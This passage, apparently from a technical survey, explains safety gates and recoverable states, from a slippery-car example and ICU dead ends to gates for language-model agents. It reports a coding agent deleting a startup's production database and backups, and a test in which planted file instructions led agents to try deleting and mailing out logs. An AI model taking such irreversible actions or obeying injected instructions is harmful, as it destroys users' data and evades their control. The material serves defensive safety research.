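This version gives every surviving state the same budget, which is sometimes too strict. Suppose the slippery car is at (7, 4) with a budget of 5%. Braking leads either to (4, 3), where the lowest achievable risk is 1%, or to (3, 3), where it is 19%. A gate that requires a risk of at most 5% in each next state would reject braking, although no better action is available. But the car reaches (3, 3) only one time in ten, so the overall risk of braking is 2.8%, which is within the budget.

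Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the budget depend on which state comes next. The agent chooses an action together with a budget for each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of the new budgets may not exceed the current budget, and no state may get a budget below its lowest achievable risk. At (7, 4), the agent can assign a budget of 19% to (3, 3) and up to 3.4% to (4, 3).

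These conditions limit the total risk whatever policy the agent follows. A failed state has a risk of 1, so its budget must be 1. The average budget never exceeds its starting value, so the probability of having failed can't exceed that value either.

In *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019) instead look for a set in which the system can remain with a given probability from every starting state in the set. This is tidier, because the same guarantee applies throughout, but it can be much stricter. At a required probability of 95%, the largest such set for the slippery car is the robust kernel. The state (7, 4) doesn't qualify, because one time in ten the car lands in (3, 3), which is too risky to belong to the set.

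Estimates of the lowest achievable risks must be exact or too high. Ordinary value iteration approaches the true values from below, so stopping it early makes states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that also computes an upper bound, but it requires knowing the probabilities of all transitions that affect safety. *ProSh* (2025) carries a budget without a known model, but its budget is an expected cost in which later violations count for less, and its two main conditions hold only approximately.

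#### What the tests found

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on six small tasks. The largest was a version of Pacman with over 100,000 states, even after they left out the coins, which don't affect safety. The limit in Pacman was a 1% probability of being caught in a game of up to 1,000 steps. They report that the shielded agent stayed within the limit on every task, both during and after training.

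Goodall and Belardinelli later compared this shield with their own simpler gate, which uses a limit at each step and a fallback. Both methods had the exact transition probabilities. The table shows two of the tasks, and higher scores are better.

| Task and required safety | Gate | Measured safety | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge crossing, 95% | Goodall and Belardinelli | 100% | 1.00 |
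| Bridge crossing, 95% | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | 97.8% | 0.93 |
| Media streaming, 96% | Goodall and Belardinelli | 95.1% | −21.4 |
| Media streaming, 96% | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | 99.0% | −26.0 |

In theory, flexible budgets allow the best possible score within the risk limit. In these tests the flexible budgets did worse, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to the difficulty of learning to choose budgets as well as actions. Their own gate fell slightly short of the required 96% on media streaming. They attribute this to measurement error, which is plausible given the reported uncertainty of 0.9 percentage points.

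A budget also doesn't distinguish bad luck from intent. In the 2025 version of media streaming, the agent breaks the rule by choosing a fast setting more than 20 times in 40 steps. The count doesn't depend on chance, so a gate could block the 21st use. Instead, the shield lets the agent choose at random and break the rule with a probability of up to 0.001. An agent that wanted to cause harm could use its whole budget that way.

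### Safe for ever, or for a fixed time

Risks compound, so if every step carries at least some fixed positive risk of failure whatever the gate does, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. At one step per second and a risk of one in a million per step, a system has a 50% chance of failing within about eight days.

If noise is unbounded, a strong enough gust can throw a drone out of any bounded safe set, wherever in the set it starts. Eisele and colleagues give this as their reason for making no claims about an infinite horizon. They define their kernel by the probability of staying safe for T steps.

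Safety for ever can have a positive probability only if the risk falls towards zero fast enough. Goodall and Belardinelli give a series of limits that does this:

εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²)

These limits add up to ε over infinitely many steps. For a total of 5%, the first step may have a risk of 3%, but the thousandth may have a risk of only about three in a hundred million. The slippery car can meet such limits by stopping, since a stopped car has no risk. A drone that has to stay in the air can't meet them, however the total is divided among the steps.

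Gao and colleagues prove more generally that any set in which a system can stay forever with a fixed positive probability contains a smaller set in which it can stay forever with certainty. The chance of staying safe forever is therefore the chance of reaching such a smaller set, which for the car means coming to a stop.

Without a refuge, the guarantee can cover only a fixed period, and it matters when that period starts. Suppose a drone has a 0.00005 risk of failure at every step. As long as it is flying, it has about a 95% chance of surviving the next 1,000 steps, so a monitor could truthfully report "95% safe" throughout the flight. But the drone's chance of surviving 100,000 steps is only 0.7%. Similarly, if 1,000 drones each fly one mission with a 5% risk of failure, about 50 of them will fail. A stated risk therefore needs to specify what it covers, such as one mission or a year of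 operation for the whole fleet.

A guarantee for T steps also allows the system to be in a dead end at step T. This may not matter if the mission ends at that step, for example because the drone has landed. Otherwise, the designer can require the system to reach a refuge by step T with the stated probability, which extends the guarantee indefinitely.

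## Learning from data which states are recoverable

The methods described so far mostly need a model of what actions do, even if only a simulator or a bound on the disturbances. For a patient in intensive care or a robot on rough ground, there may be no model good enough to use. Researchers then have to use records of what people or machines did, and what happened next, to estimate which states are recoverable.

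### Tracing a failure back to the mistake

In the cell world, the car accelerated at (9, 3), braked through (5, 4), (2, 3) and (0, 2), and hit the lorry. A log of this run contains one failure, at the last step. A program trained to predict failure at the next step would mark (0, 2) as dangerous and miss (5, 4). Marking every state before the crash as dangerous would wrongly include (9, 3), from which the driver could easily have stopped.

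A value function can carry the failure label back to the right place. Let Q(x, u) be the highest minimum margin still achievable after taking action u in state x. Each line of the log gives a state x, an action u, a margin ℓ(x) and a next state x', which is enough for the update

Q(x, u) ← min{ℓ(x), max Q(x', u')}

where the maximum is over the next action u'. This is the recursion used to compute the kernel, with a recorded transition in place of f.

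Because of the maximum, (9, 3) keeps a good value as long as one action from it leads to a state with a good value. But the maximum also makes dead ends slow to confirm. Suppose the program starts with every state marked recoverable and learns about each state separately. It will reclassify (5, 4) only after every action has failed from there and from every state that can follow. Even for this small car, that takes 11 different crashes. A neural network needs fewer crashes because it generalises from similar states, but its estimate for any particular state is then partly a guess.

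Each update also moves the label back by only one step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is slow when the failure comes long after the mistake, and that errors in the estimate at x' spread to x. Their method picks a random number of steps n, takes the worst margin recorded over those steps, and includes the estimate at the last state with a probability that shrinks as n grows. They tested it on simulated and real humanoid robots and report more accurate boundaries and margins than with one-step updates. But their function describes one fixed walking policy, so when it predicts a fall, a different policy might still keep the robot upright.

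### Why training discounts the future

Data can't always rule out the wrong solutions of the undiscounted recursion. For example, a car that stays parked three cells from the lorry should have a value of 3. If a network's initial estimate is −5, the update gives min{3, −5}, which leaves the estimate at −5.

Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted version in 2019:

V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u))}

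with γ between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.9, the parked car's estimate goes from −5 to −4.2 and keeps closing a tenth of its remaining distance to 3 at each update. In general, one update brings any two estimates closer together by at least a factor of γ, which makes the update a *contraction*. The undiscounted update is not one, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a contraction guarantees convergence to a single solution when a program learns from one-step updates. (That guarantee doesn't carry over automatically to neural networks.)

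Discounting, though, mixes the current margin into the value, so a car that still has free cells looks better than it is. The table gives the discounted value of the dead end (5, 4), with ℓ equal to the number of free cells.

| γ | Value at (5, 4) | Classified as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.81 | recoverable |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | dead end |
| 0.99 | −0.90 | dead end |
| 1 | −1 | dead end |

The discounted value is never below the true one, so even a perfectly trained function can classify dead ends as recoverable, but it never excludes a recoverable state. This outer approximation is unsafe for a gate, so trainers usually raise γ towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) is part of a line of work that looks for discounted recursions that preserve the meaning of the original value. Learned functions of this kind are also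 used outside robotics, for example in the ReGuard guardrail for language-model agents.

### Dead ends in reinforcement learning

In 2019, Fatemi and co-authors studied agents that explore by trial and error in environments where chance plays a part. They defined a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome follows with probability 1. They also proposed a *security condition*. If an action leads to a dead end or immediate failure with probability at least λ, the agent may choose that action with probability at most 1 − λ.

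Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, adapted this to fixed records. They give a reward of −1 for a bad outcome and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The optimal value Q_D(s, a) is then minus the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome after action a, and a state is a dead end exactly when Q_D is −1 for every action. A policy satisfies the security condition if

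π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing a in s.

This condition is weaker than a gate because it completely forbids only actions that are certain to lead to failure. An action with a 50% chance of leading to a dead end may still be chosen half the time, which adds a 25% risk in a single step. If every available action is risky, the caps can also add up to less than 1, and then no policy satisfies them. The condition makes more sense for an agent that has to explore, or as a warning about particular actions, than as a guarantee.

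### Looking for dead ends in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to intensive-care records from the MIMIC-III database. They used the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The data included 44 measurements, averaged over four-hour steps. The 25 possible treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

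One neural network condensed each patient's history into a state. A second estimated Q_D, and a third estimated the highest achievable probability of recovery. Every record ends in discharge or death, so in theory the last two networks give the same information, and the third acted as a check on the second. To compensate for the small number of deaths, each training batch of 64 transitions included two from the final steps of patients who died.

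The exact threshold for a dead end is −1, but the researchers raised a "red flag" at −0.25, or at a recovery value of 0.75. They applied these thresholds to the median over the 25 treatments, because the treatment with the best score might score well only through an estimation error. A red flag is therefore a much weaker claim than "death is unavoidable".

They tested the networks on 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived:

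- 24 hours before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.
- Up to 48 hours before death, it classified 2.7% of the patients who died as already in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.
- 32.6% of the patients who died stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

Far more patients survived than died, so even these tiny false-positive rates can make false alarms a sizable share of all flags. If the 48-hour rates applied to the whole test group, the method would flag about eight patients who died and five who survived.

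The researchers also looked at 151 patients with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag (yellow is a looser warning). On average, the 77 who survived and the 74 who died looked similar before the flag and diverged afterwards. The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, and the networks rated other treatments well above the ones the doctors gave. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that treatment choices may have contributed to some patients entering dead ends.

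The flagged states may be dead ends, but the records can't establish it. A state is a dead end only if no treatment could have saved the patient, and each record shows only the treatments the patient received. A flagged patient's death therefore doesn't prove that the state was a dead end, although survival proves that it wasn't. Doctors also give stronger treatment to patients who are getting worse, sometimes because of signs that the database doesn't contain, so a harmless treatment can look dangerous. And a "death" in the study could be the point at which a patient asked for treatment to stop, in which case the label partly reflects a human decision.

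Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to assess the treatments it advised against. They warn that even red flags are not mathematical dead ends and that nobody should use them to deny care. The study provides stronger evidence that the method can detect deterioration than that it can identify patients who are beyond saving.

### How large a penalty has to be

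A simpler approach is to train an agent on its ordinary task and subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it fails. Massiani, Heim and colleagues proved in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) that a finite penalty is enough for deterministic systems in which every dead end leads to failure within some fixed number of steps. With any penalty above a certain threshold, every optimal policy stays in the viability kernel and earns as much reward as any other policy that stays there.

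To see why, suppose an agent that has entered a dead end can earn at most R per step before it fails, where R is not negative. With a discount factor γ, its total value is then at most

R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) − pγ^T

If the penalty p is large enough, leaving the kernel gives the agent a lower return than staying in it, even counting the reward for the step that leaves. But the agent discounts a penalty T steps away by γ^T, so the required penalty can grow like 1/γ^T. With γ = 0.9, this factor is about 2.9 for T = 10 and about 38,000 for T = 100. In the example of the 30-day website certificate, an agent that acts once per second with γ = 0.999 could need a penalty with more than 1,100 digits.

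It is therefore hardest to deter a learner from entering the dead ends where failure takes longest. Massiani and colleagues conclude that it is better to penalise an earlier sign that failure is inevitable, if the designer can recognise one.

The threshold also depends on what the agent is rewarded for. It was computed for a simplified satellite with two state variables, γ = 0.6 and a motor too weak to escape from some orbits. When the only reward was for reaching a stable orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When the agent earned 1 per step for being at roughly the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty needed was 111, because the agent could collect rewards while passing through that height on its way to a crash.

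A penalty for failure can't set an acceptable level of risk. Suppose one action is safe and earns nothing, and another earns a reward but leads to failure. The best policy always takes the risk if the penalty is below some threshold and never takes it if the penalty is above. Exactly at the threshold, all mixtures of the two actions are equally good, so nothing makes the agent choose the one with the permitted risk.

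These results apply to exactly optimal policies. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis no longer holds when a neural network approximates the value function, because errors outside the kernel then affect values inside it. Very large penalties can also make training unstable. Whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for such networks is an open question.

### Keeping options open

The bonus for varied choices in *Viability of Future Actions* depends on entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. If n actions from a state keep the system in the kernel, a safe policy's entropy there is at most ln n. For the car, this limit is 0.69 at (9, 3) and 0 at (3, 3). This limit explains why the agents tended to avoid states with few admissible actions.

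But the bonus also gives every action some probability, including fatal ones, so no finite penalty makes the policy completely safe. Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty can make the probability of fatal actions as small as the designer likes, and that always taking the policy's most likely action is then safe. A larger bonus requires a larger penalty.

In one test, a simulated pendulum received rewards for leaning towards 40°, an angle at which its motor was too weak to hold it, and a penalty of 90 for passing 90°. Agents trained with a larger entropy bonus settled closer to upright. The researchers trained the agents without noise, then disturbed their actions in 100 test runs for each setting, and those with larger bonuses withstood stronger disturbances. A hopping robot also became more robust, but it moved more slowly, and with a high bonus some training runs produced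 a robot that just stood still. Nobody has proved the link between entropy and robustness, so the evidence for it comes from these experiments.

### Failing only in a learned model

All these agents still have to fail during training. Eisele and colleagues move most of the failures into a model learned from data. They train several networks to predict the next state and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the model is unreliable. They then train a safety filter inside the model to avoid both failures and unreliable regions. The filtered agent collects real data, which improves the model and expands the region the agent can use.

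They tested this on a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17. Over ten training runs per task, the method had at most a hundredth as many failures as each of three alternatives. On the cart, it failed at most once per run. It scored higher than the other safety methods on the cart and about the same as the better of them on the walker. A method with no safety mechanism scored higher than it on both tasks.

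The comparison counts only failures that occurred after an initial dataset was collected, and that data also has to be collected safely. The filter protects the real system only where the model is accurate. On the walker, the reliable region grew slowly and performance stopped improving, which the researchers list as a limitation.

### Errors near the boundary

If a learned function classifies a dead end as recoverable, the gate loses its guarantee, but a failure eventually reveals the error. Misclassifying a recoverable state as a dead end only reduces performance, but the error can last indefinitely because the gate keeps the system out of that state, where it would collect the data needed to correct the mistake.

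Judging a state by its best-looking action makes a dead end more likely to pass as recoverable. Suppose a dead end has ten actions, and the function has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rating each one as safe. The chance that at least one looks safe is almost 10%, and with 1,000 actions it is nearly 100%. Fatemi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the median, but the median would classify the recoverable state (3, 3) as a dead end, because only one of the car's three actions there is safe.

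Data are usually scarcest near the kernel's boundary, where they matter most, because competent drivers seldom go there and careless drivers who do soon crash. Random exploration doesn't help much. From (6, 4), the car survives only if the driver brakes four times in a row, which a driver choosing among three actions at random does about once in 81 attempts. From (5, 4), the car never survives. It would take about 240 random runs from (6, 4) to have a 95% chance of seeing the car survive at least once, which would show that the two states differ.

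Training makes this worse, because it usually minimises the average error over the data, and little of the data comes from the boundary. Eisele and colleagues therefore start many simulated runs from states on earlier failed runs. Failures increased when they removed both this emphasis and a similar one on successful runs. Chen and colleagues push their robot towards a fall at the start of each training run. They label a run as safe if it ends safely, which they acknowledge can be wrong. A recording that stopped just after the car's fourth acceleration would also be labelled safe.

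A learner can also mistake a policy's own failures for unavoidable ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) points out that a function trained on the task policy's failures can label recoverable states as dead ends, especially where the agent has explored little. The paper instead estimates the lowest achievable discounted cost of failure. This is 0 in recoverable states and at least γ^(H−1) in dead ends, if a dead end always leads to failure within H steps. With γ = 0.99, the minimum gap is 0.37 for H = 100 but only about 0.00004 for H = 1,000, so a small estimation error would be enough to hide a slow failure.

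The boundary has to be accurate everywhere if the agent might propose any action, but not if the gate serves one known policy. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, consider a gate that replaces each proposal with the nearest action it allows. For each proposal, the gate only has to allow the nearest safe action and exclude the fatal actions that are at least as close. In a toy hovercraft problem with one state variable, their program learned a nearly safe policy from 196 samples and four failures, even though it left out 43% of the safe state–action pairs.

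### Verifying and repairing afterwards

A learned set can still have a full guarantee if someone proves that it is control-invariant and lies inside K. The proof doesn't depend on how the set was found, so training can supply a candidate and a verifier can check it. But the check has to cover every state in the set, not only the training data, and it needs a model of the system or at least reliable bounds on its behavior.

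When the verifier finds a failure, retraining may fix it but create new ones elsewhere. ReachECO, by Kresse and colleagues, makes local repairs instead. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and assign one action to each. Its main example is a type of network that can be converted exactly into a circuit, so a repair can change the action in one cell without affecting the others.

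Suppose such a controller drives the cell-world car from (9, 3) into the lorry. ReachECO searches backward from the crash and finds no way to avoid it until (9, 3), where it changes the action to holding speed. Preventing different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so ReachECO looks for a set of repairs that prevents them all. It then resumes verification from the earliest step that the changes affect.

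Kresse and colleagues proved that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model, either for ever or for the number of steps checked. The procedure can also return "unknown", but the controller may still be repairable, because the verifier overestimates which states the system can reach. They report successful repairs in simulations of adaptive cruise control, docking and driving a car in two dimensions.

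Without a model or reliable bounds, testing is the only way to estimate which states are recoverable. If 3,000 randomly chosen starting states produce no failures, the failure rate for states chosen in the same way is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. An agent that has learned which proposals get past the gate doesn't choose its states at random, so it may find the remaining errors far more often than the test suggests.

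## Gates for language-model agents

An agent that edits databases and sends email can reach a state that is still safe but from which it cannot avoid an unsafe one, like a car that no longer has room to brake. To apply the theory to such an agent, a designer must first define its states, its actions and which states count as safe.

### State, actions and safe set

An action is a tool call with its arguments, such as "transfer £400 to this account". Waiting counts as an action too. The transition function describes what each call does to files, accounts and people.

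K depends on the rules, such as those in the table below. The state usually needs to include more than a list of files or a bank balance to show whether the agent can keep following those rules.

| Fact | Rule | Dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Staff must get their salaries on the 28th | The agent has deleted the only account that can approve them, and nobody can restore it in time |
| Backups | Customer records must never be lost | The agent has deleted the last backup, and the disk may fail before it can make another |
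| Money already promised | The account must never be overdrawn | The balance is £1,000 with no income, and a contract will take £400 a month for three months |
| Deadlines | The tax return is due tomorrow | The return takes two days, and nobody has started it |
| Messages sent | The hotel must honour every booking | Two guests hold confirmations for the last room |

The backup example is a dead end only if disk failure counts as a disturbance. In every row, the agent's last call may have looked ordinary. For example, "Confirm the booking" is the same text whether or not an earlier message gave the room away.

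### A deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Most of the public details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the code editor Cursor. The agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider, Railway. The volume held both the live data and the recent backups, so a single call removed them all. The newest surviving backup was three months old, so PocketOS began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. In a post quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), Crane complained that Railway asked for no confirmation and that nothing limited the call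 to one environment.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This reply is weak evidence of what caused the call, but a gate whose transition function contained the same mistake would have approved the deletion. A "backup exists" flag would not have helped either, because it was true until the call. The state needed to record whether the backup would survive the loss of the volume.

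On Crane's account, PocketOS was already exposed before the agent did anything. If something else, such as a hardware fault, could also have destroyed the volume, the company was outside the robust kernel for the rule that customer records must never be lost. A recent backup stored elsewhere would have put the company inside that kernel.

### ReGuard

ReGuard is a gate designed to estimate recoverability for language-model agents. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained it from a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, in *From Refusal to Recovery*. In their main test, an agent steers a simulated car past two round obstacles to the far end of a track. The car moves at constant speed, so it can't stop. At each step, the agent reads a description of the car's position, heading and distances, then chooses left, straight or right. The safety margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge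 of the track.

A language model gives a score to every word fragment it might write next. ReGuard is a language model trained so that these scores become safety values. Its score for the letter that means "steer left" estimates how well the drive can still go if the car steers left now and then drives as well as possible. This is the function Q from the last section, with a text description in place of coordinates. The driving version also requires the car to reach the end of the track. ReGuard allows a proposed action if its value is positive and otherwise substitutes its own highest-valued action, so one network supplies both the check and the fallback. Training by trial and error in the simulator took 66 hours on one graphics card.

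Each system first chose every action itself. The researchers also asked it whether particular actions were safe, and compared its answers with what happened when its own fallback took over after those actions.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed | Safe actions it rated safe | Unsafe actions it rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with the true coordinates | 85.2% | 13.2% | 100% | 100% |
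| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 99% | 56% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 2% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% | 95% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% | 52% | 58% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the controller with the true coordinates, even though it only read text. The three models below it in the table were not trained on the task and date from 2024 and 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

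ReGuard approved 44% of the actions from which its own fallback went on to fail (last column). Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. The overestimate has to come from errors in learning rather than from discounting during training, which makes values too low when the recursion includes a goal.

#### A monitor that reacts too late

For comparison, the researchers trained a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, a classifier that flags unsafe text. Their version was a learned next-state check that predicted whether the next state would be a failure. They paired it with a fallback that completed 81.9% of drives when it steered the whole way. The pair did not substantially improve on agents with no gate. By the time the monitor predicted a failure, the car was usually too close to the obstacle for any steering to help.

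A good fallback is of little use if the gate switches to it only after the system has reached a state it cannot recover from. ReGuard learned the check and the fallback together and intervened earlier. It gave the highest success rate with each of three agents of different sizes, without retraining.

The LlamaGuard-style monitor had the lowest failure rate when its response was just to stop, because the simulation ended at the alarm, before the car could hit anything. A real car would have kept moving. Readers of such results should therefore check how many tasks succeeded as well as how many failed.

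#### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout. The cart could start over budget, because the rule applied only at checkout. With k removals left (and one of each item), a cart is recoverable exactly when

total price − sum of the k highest prices ≤ $50

Suppose the items cost $40, $30, $20, $15 and $10, and the agent has two removals left. Removing the two most expensive items leaves $45. If the agent removes the $10 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $65, so it can no longer meet the budget, even though that removal brought the total closer to it.

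ReGuard succeeded on seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o without special training. The untrained 1B model that ReGuard started from succeeded on five. The driving result is better evidence, because eight carts are too few to conclude much and a short program could apply the formula without error.

In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver instructed to ignore anything that didn't sound urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so this mostly tested whether it could persuade the driver. Persuasion matters because a fallback that depends on a person fails if the person doesn't listen.

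Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They also say that many kinds of agent still lack reliable simulators for training, and that each trained gate covers one fixed rule.

### A risk bound from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses logs to bound the probability that an agent does irreversible harm within T steps. A company probably has logs even if it has no simulator of its file system.

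An engineer first picks a short list of yes/no facts, called *predicates*, such as "the agent has write access". Their values make up the state. The engineer also lists the states each call could lead to and takes their probabilities from the logs.

For each state and action, the program counts outcomes over the first n logged visits and ignores the rest. The engineer has to fix n before looking at the logs. Otherwise the choice could favour whatever happened to come up, since the logging agent's decisions depended on earlier outcomes. The program then considers every probability distribution whose total difference from the observed one is at most

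β = √((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ))

where k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of state–action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the accepted chance that any of these ranges misses the truth. With n = 4,000, k = 2, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, each probability could be off by about 3.2 percentage points. If the logs contain fewer than n visits, the program allows any distribution over the listed outcomes.

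Finally, it computes the risk with j steps left:

Vⱼ(s) = max over permitted actions a, max over allowed distributions q, of Σ q(s')Vⱼ₋₁(s')

The value is 1 in unsafe states and 0 once the agent has halted. At each step, the recursion uses the worst permitted action, rather than the best action as in the earlier section's stochastic viability kernel, because the model might propose any of them. The bound therefore holds for any model behind the gate, including a malicious one, and the company can replace the model without recomputing the bound. To design the gate, the program starts with every action permitted and removes actions until the risk from the starting state is within the budget.

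#### Seven controllers

Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system with six actions. To cause harm, an agent could either gain write access to the production directory without confirmation and then write or delete there, or delete elsewhere and then send data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either.

A gate that treated the observed frequencies as exact gave these hazards zero probability and certified zero risk, but an adversarial controller then caused harm every time. The robust gate assumed that an action missing from the logs could lead to any of its listed outcomes, so it blocked any such action that might end in harm. It forbade only 4.2% of the state–action pairs.

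The researchers then ran seven controllers for 150 episodes each. One was the scripted agent, and the others were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two levels of randomness. In 39 of the 150 episodes, the first file the agent read contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the gate, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0 to 84.7% across controllers. With the gate, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe, which puts the average rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

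The gate's effect on task success depended on the model. At the less random setting, the 7B model obeyed the planted instruction in 31 of 39 episodes without the gate. When the gate was on, it blocked all 39 deletions the model attempted, and the model's overall success rate stayed at 55.3%. The 3B model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a refusal it went back and got the confirmation it had skipped. The 1.5B model began every episode with a forbidden call and never finished the task.

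These are good results for a small sandbox. But the same predicates defined both the gate's state and the harm it was supposed to prevent, so the test could not reveal a hazard the engineers had not described.

The proof also assumes that the predicates capture everything in the agent's history that affects the next state. When Baheri and Wei removed the predicate for confirmation, a statistical test on the logs detected the omission in four of seven state–action pairs. They stress that passing such a test doesn't prove that the predicates are complete. If the rest of the history can shift the next-state probabilities by a total of η, the risk bound over T steps grows by up to Tη/2. For ten steps and η = 0.02, that is ten percentage points, twice the 5% risk budget in the file-system test.

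### When halting is not safe

Baheri and Wei also assume that the agent can halt from any state that isn't already unsafe, and that nothing bad happens afterwards. Every safe state is then recoverable, so the certificate doesn't have to account for a gap between safe and recoverable states. It still has to account for chance and for risk that accumulates over many steps.

The assumption is reasonable in their sandbox, where leaving a file unwritten hurts nobody. It is false for many jobs that people would like to give to agents. Take an agent that is converting a database to a new format in ten batches. Each minute it can convert one batch or change one back. The maintenance window lasts ten minutes, and when it closes the whole database must be in a single format. After i batches, with w minutes left, finishing takes 10 − i minutes and undoing takes i, so

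(i, w) is recoverable exactly when w ≥ min(i, 10 − i)

After five minutes of steady work, the agent is at (5, 5) and can still finish or undo the work. If it halts for one minute, it reaches (5, 4), which is a dead end because finishing and undoing each take five minutes and only four remain. A gate that spent that minute refusing proposals would have the same effect. In the paper's model, a refused proposal takes no time and leaves the state unchanged, so this kind of failure can't occur.

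A trading agent has a similar problem when it has borrowed shares and sold them, because it must eventually buy them back. If it halts before then, the price can keep rising, and the loss has no upper limit. To stop safely, it first has to close the position, which requires an open market and a seller. An agent that controls a running physical system, such as a car or the cooling in a server room, may have even less time.

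In their paper, halting means handing control to a human, who then acts as a fallback policy. This does not by itself solve the problem. At (5, 4), a database administrator would have no more options than the agent had, and even at (5, 5), they would have to start work immediately.

A designer can keep the method without assuming that halting is safe everywhere by restricting T to the states where it is safe. For the database, those are the states with i = 0 or i = 10. (Some databases can group changes and automatically undo an interrupted job, which makes halting safe again.) The gate then needs a verified plan to reach T from every other state it allows, as in the section on fallback policies. The recursion for the risk still works, but the search for a gate may fail because a gate that permits only "halt" is no longer guaranteed to meet the risk budget. The designer has to find a control-invariant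 set instead.

### Histories, predictions and single events

Most gates for language-model agents don't estimate recoverability. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes several. Progent checks a call's tool name and arguments, ToolGate checks conditions on a recorded state before and after a call, and FORGE can apply rules about earlier events.

#### Ray's theory of enforcement

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies which rules a gate can enforce if it must decide before each action and can't undo anything. The gate has access to the history of executed actions, which is called *good* if at least one infinite continuation obeys the rule. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule without ever altering a compliant run exactly when every violation shows up after finitely many actions and the gate can recognise good histories.

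This resembles recoverability, but the theory contains no transition function, so the continuation can be any sequence of actions, whether or not it is possible in the world. Blocking also has no effect in the theory, so a gate can always block forever and count as safe.

Under a rule that the next action after a payment must be its confirmation, the gate blocks every other action until the agent proposes the confirmation. If the agent never does, the gate blocks for ever, and by Ray's definition no violation has occurred. But if the bank cancels unconfirmed payments after an hour, the payment is lost. Ray acknowledges that the theorem leaves out the delay and other side effects of blocking.

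His experiments show that blocking does change what happens next. He ran an agent on 389 tasks containing attacks, with and without a gate that used a 3B language model as its judge. In 34 tasks, an attack succeeded only without the gate, but in five it succeeded only with the gate. With a 7B judge that blocked less often, an attack succeeded only without the gate in 29 tasks and only with it in 22. Because a refusal can lead an agent to take actions it would not otherwise have taken, records of an agent running without a gate can't show how it will behave with one.

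Ray also found that no algorithm can always decide whether a rule set forbids anything at all if the rules use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A more restricted language avoids this problem and still covers spending caps, quotas and "send nothing after access is revoked".

#### SafetyDrift

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) summarises an agent's history with three facts: the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and how reversible its actions are. Twelve rules convert these facts into one of five risk levels. The highest is a violation, such as reading sensitive data and then making an irreversible network call.

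They recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and programming tasks and estimated how often each level leads to the next. They call a state a "point of no return" if the estimated chance of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. In communication tasks, even the "mild" level exceeded this threshold, at 85.1%. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% from every level.

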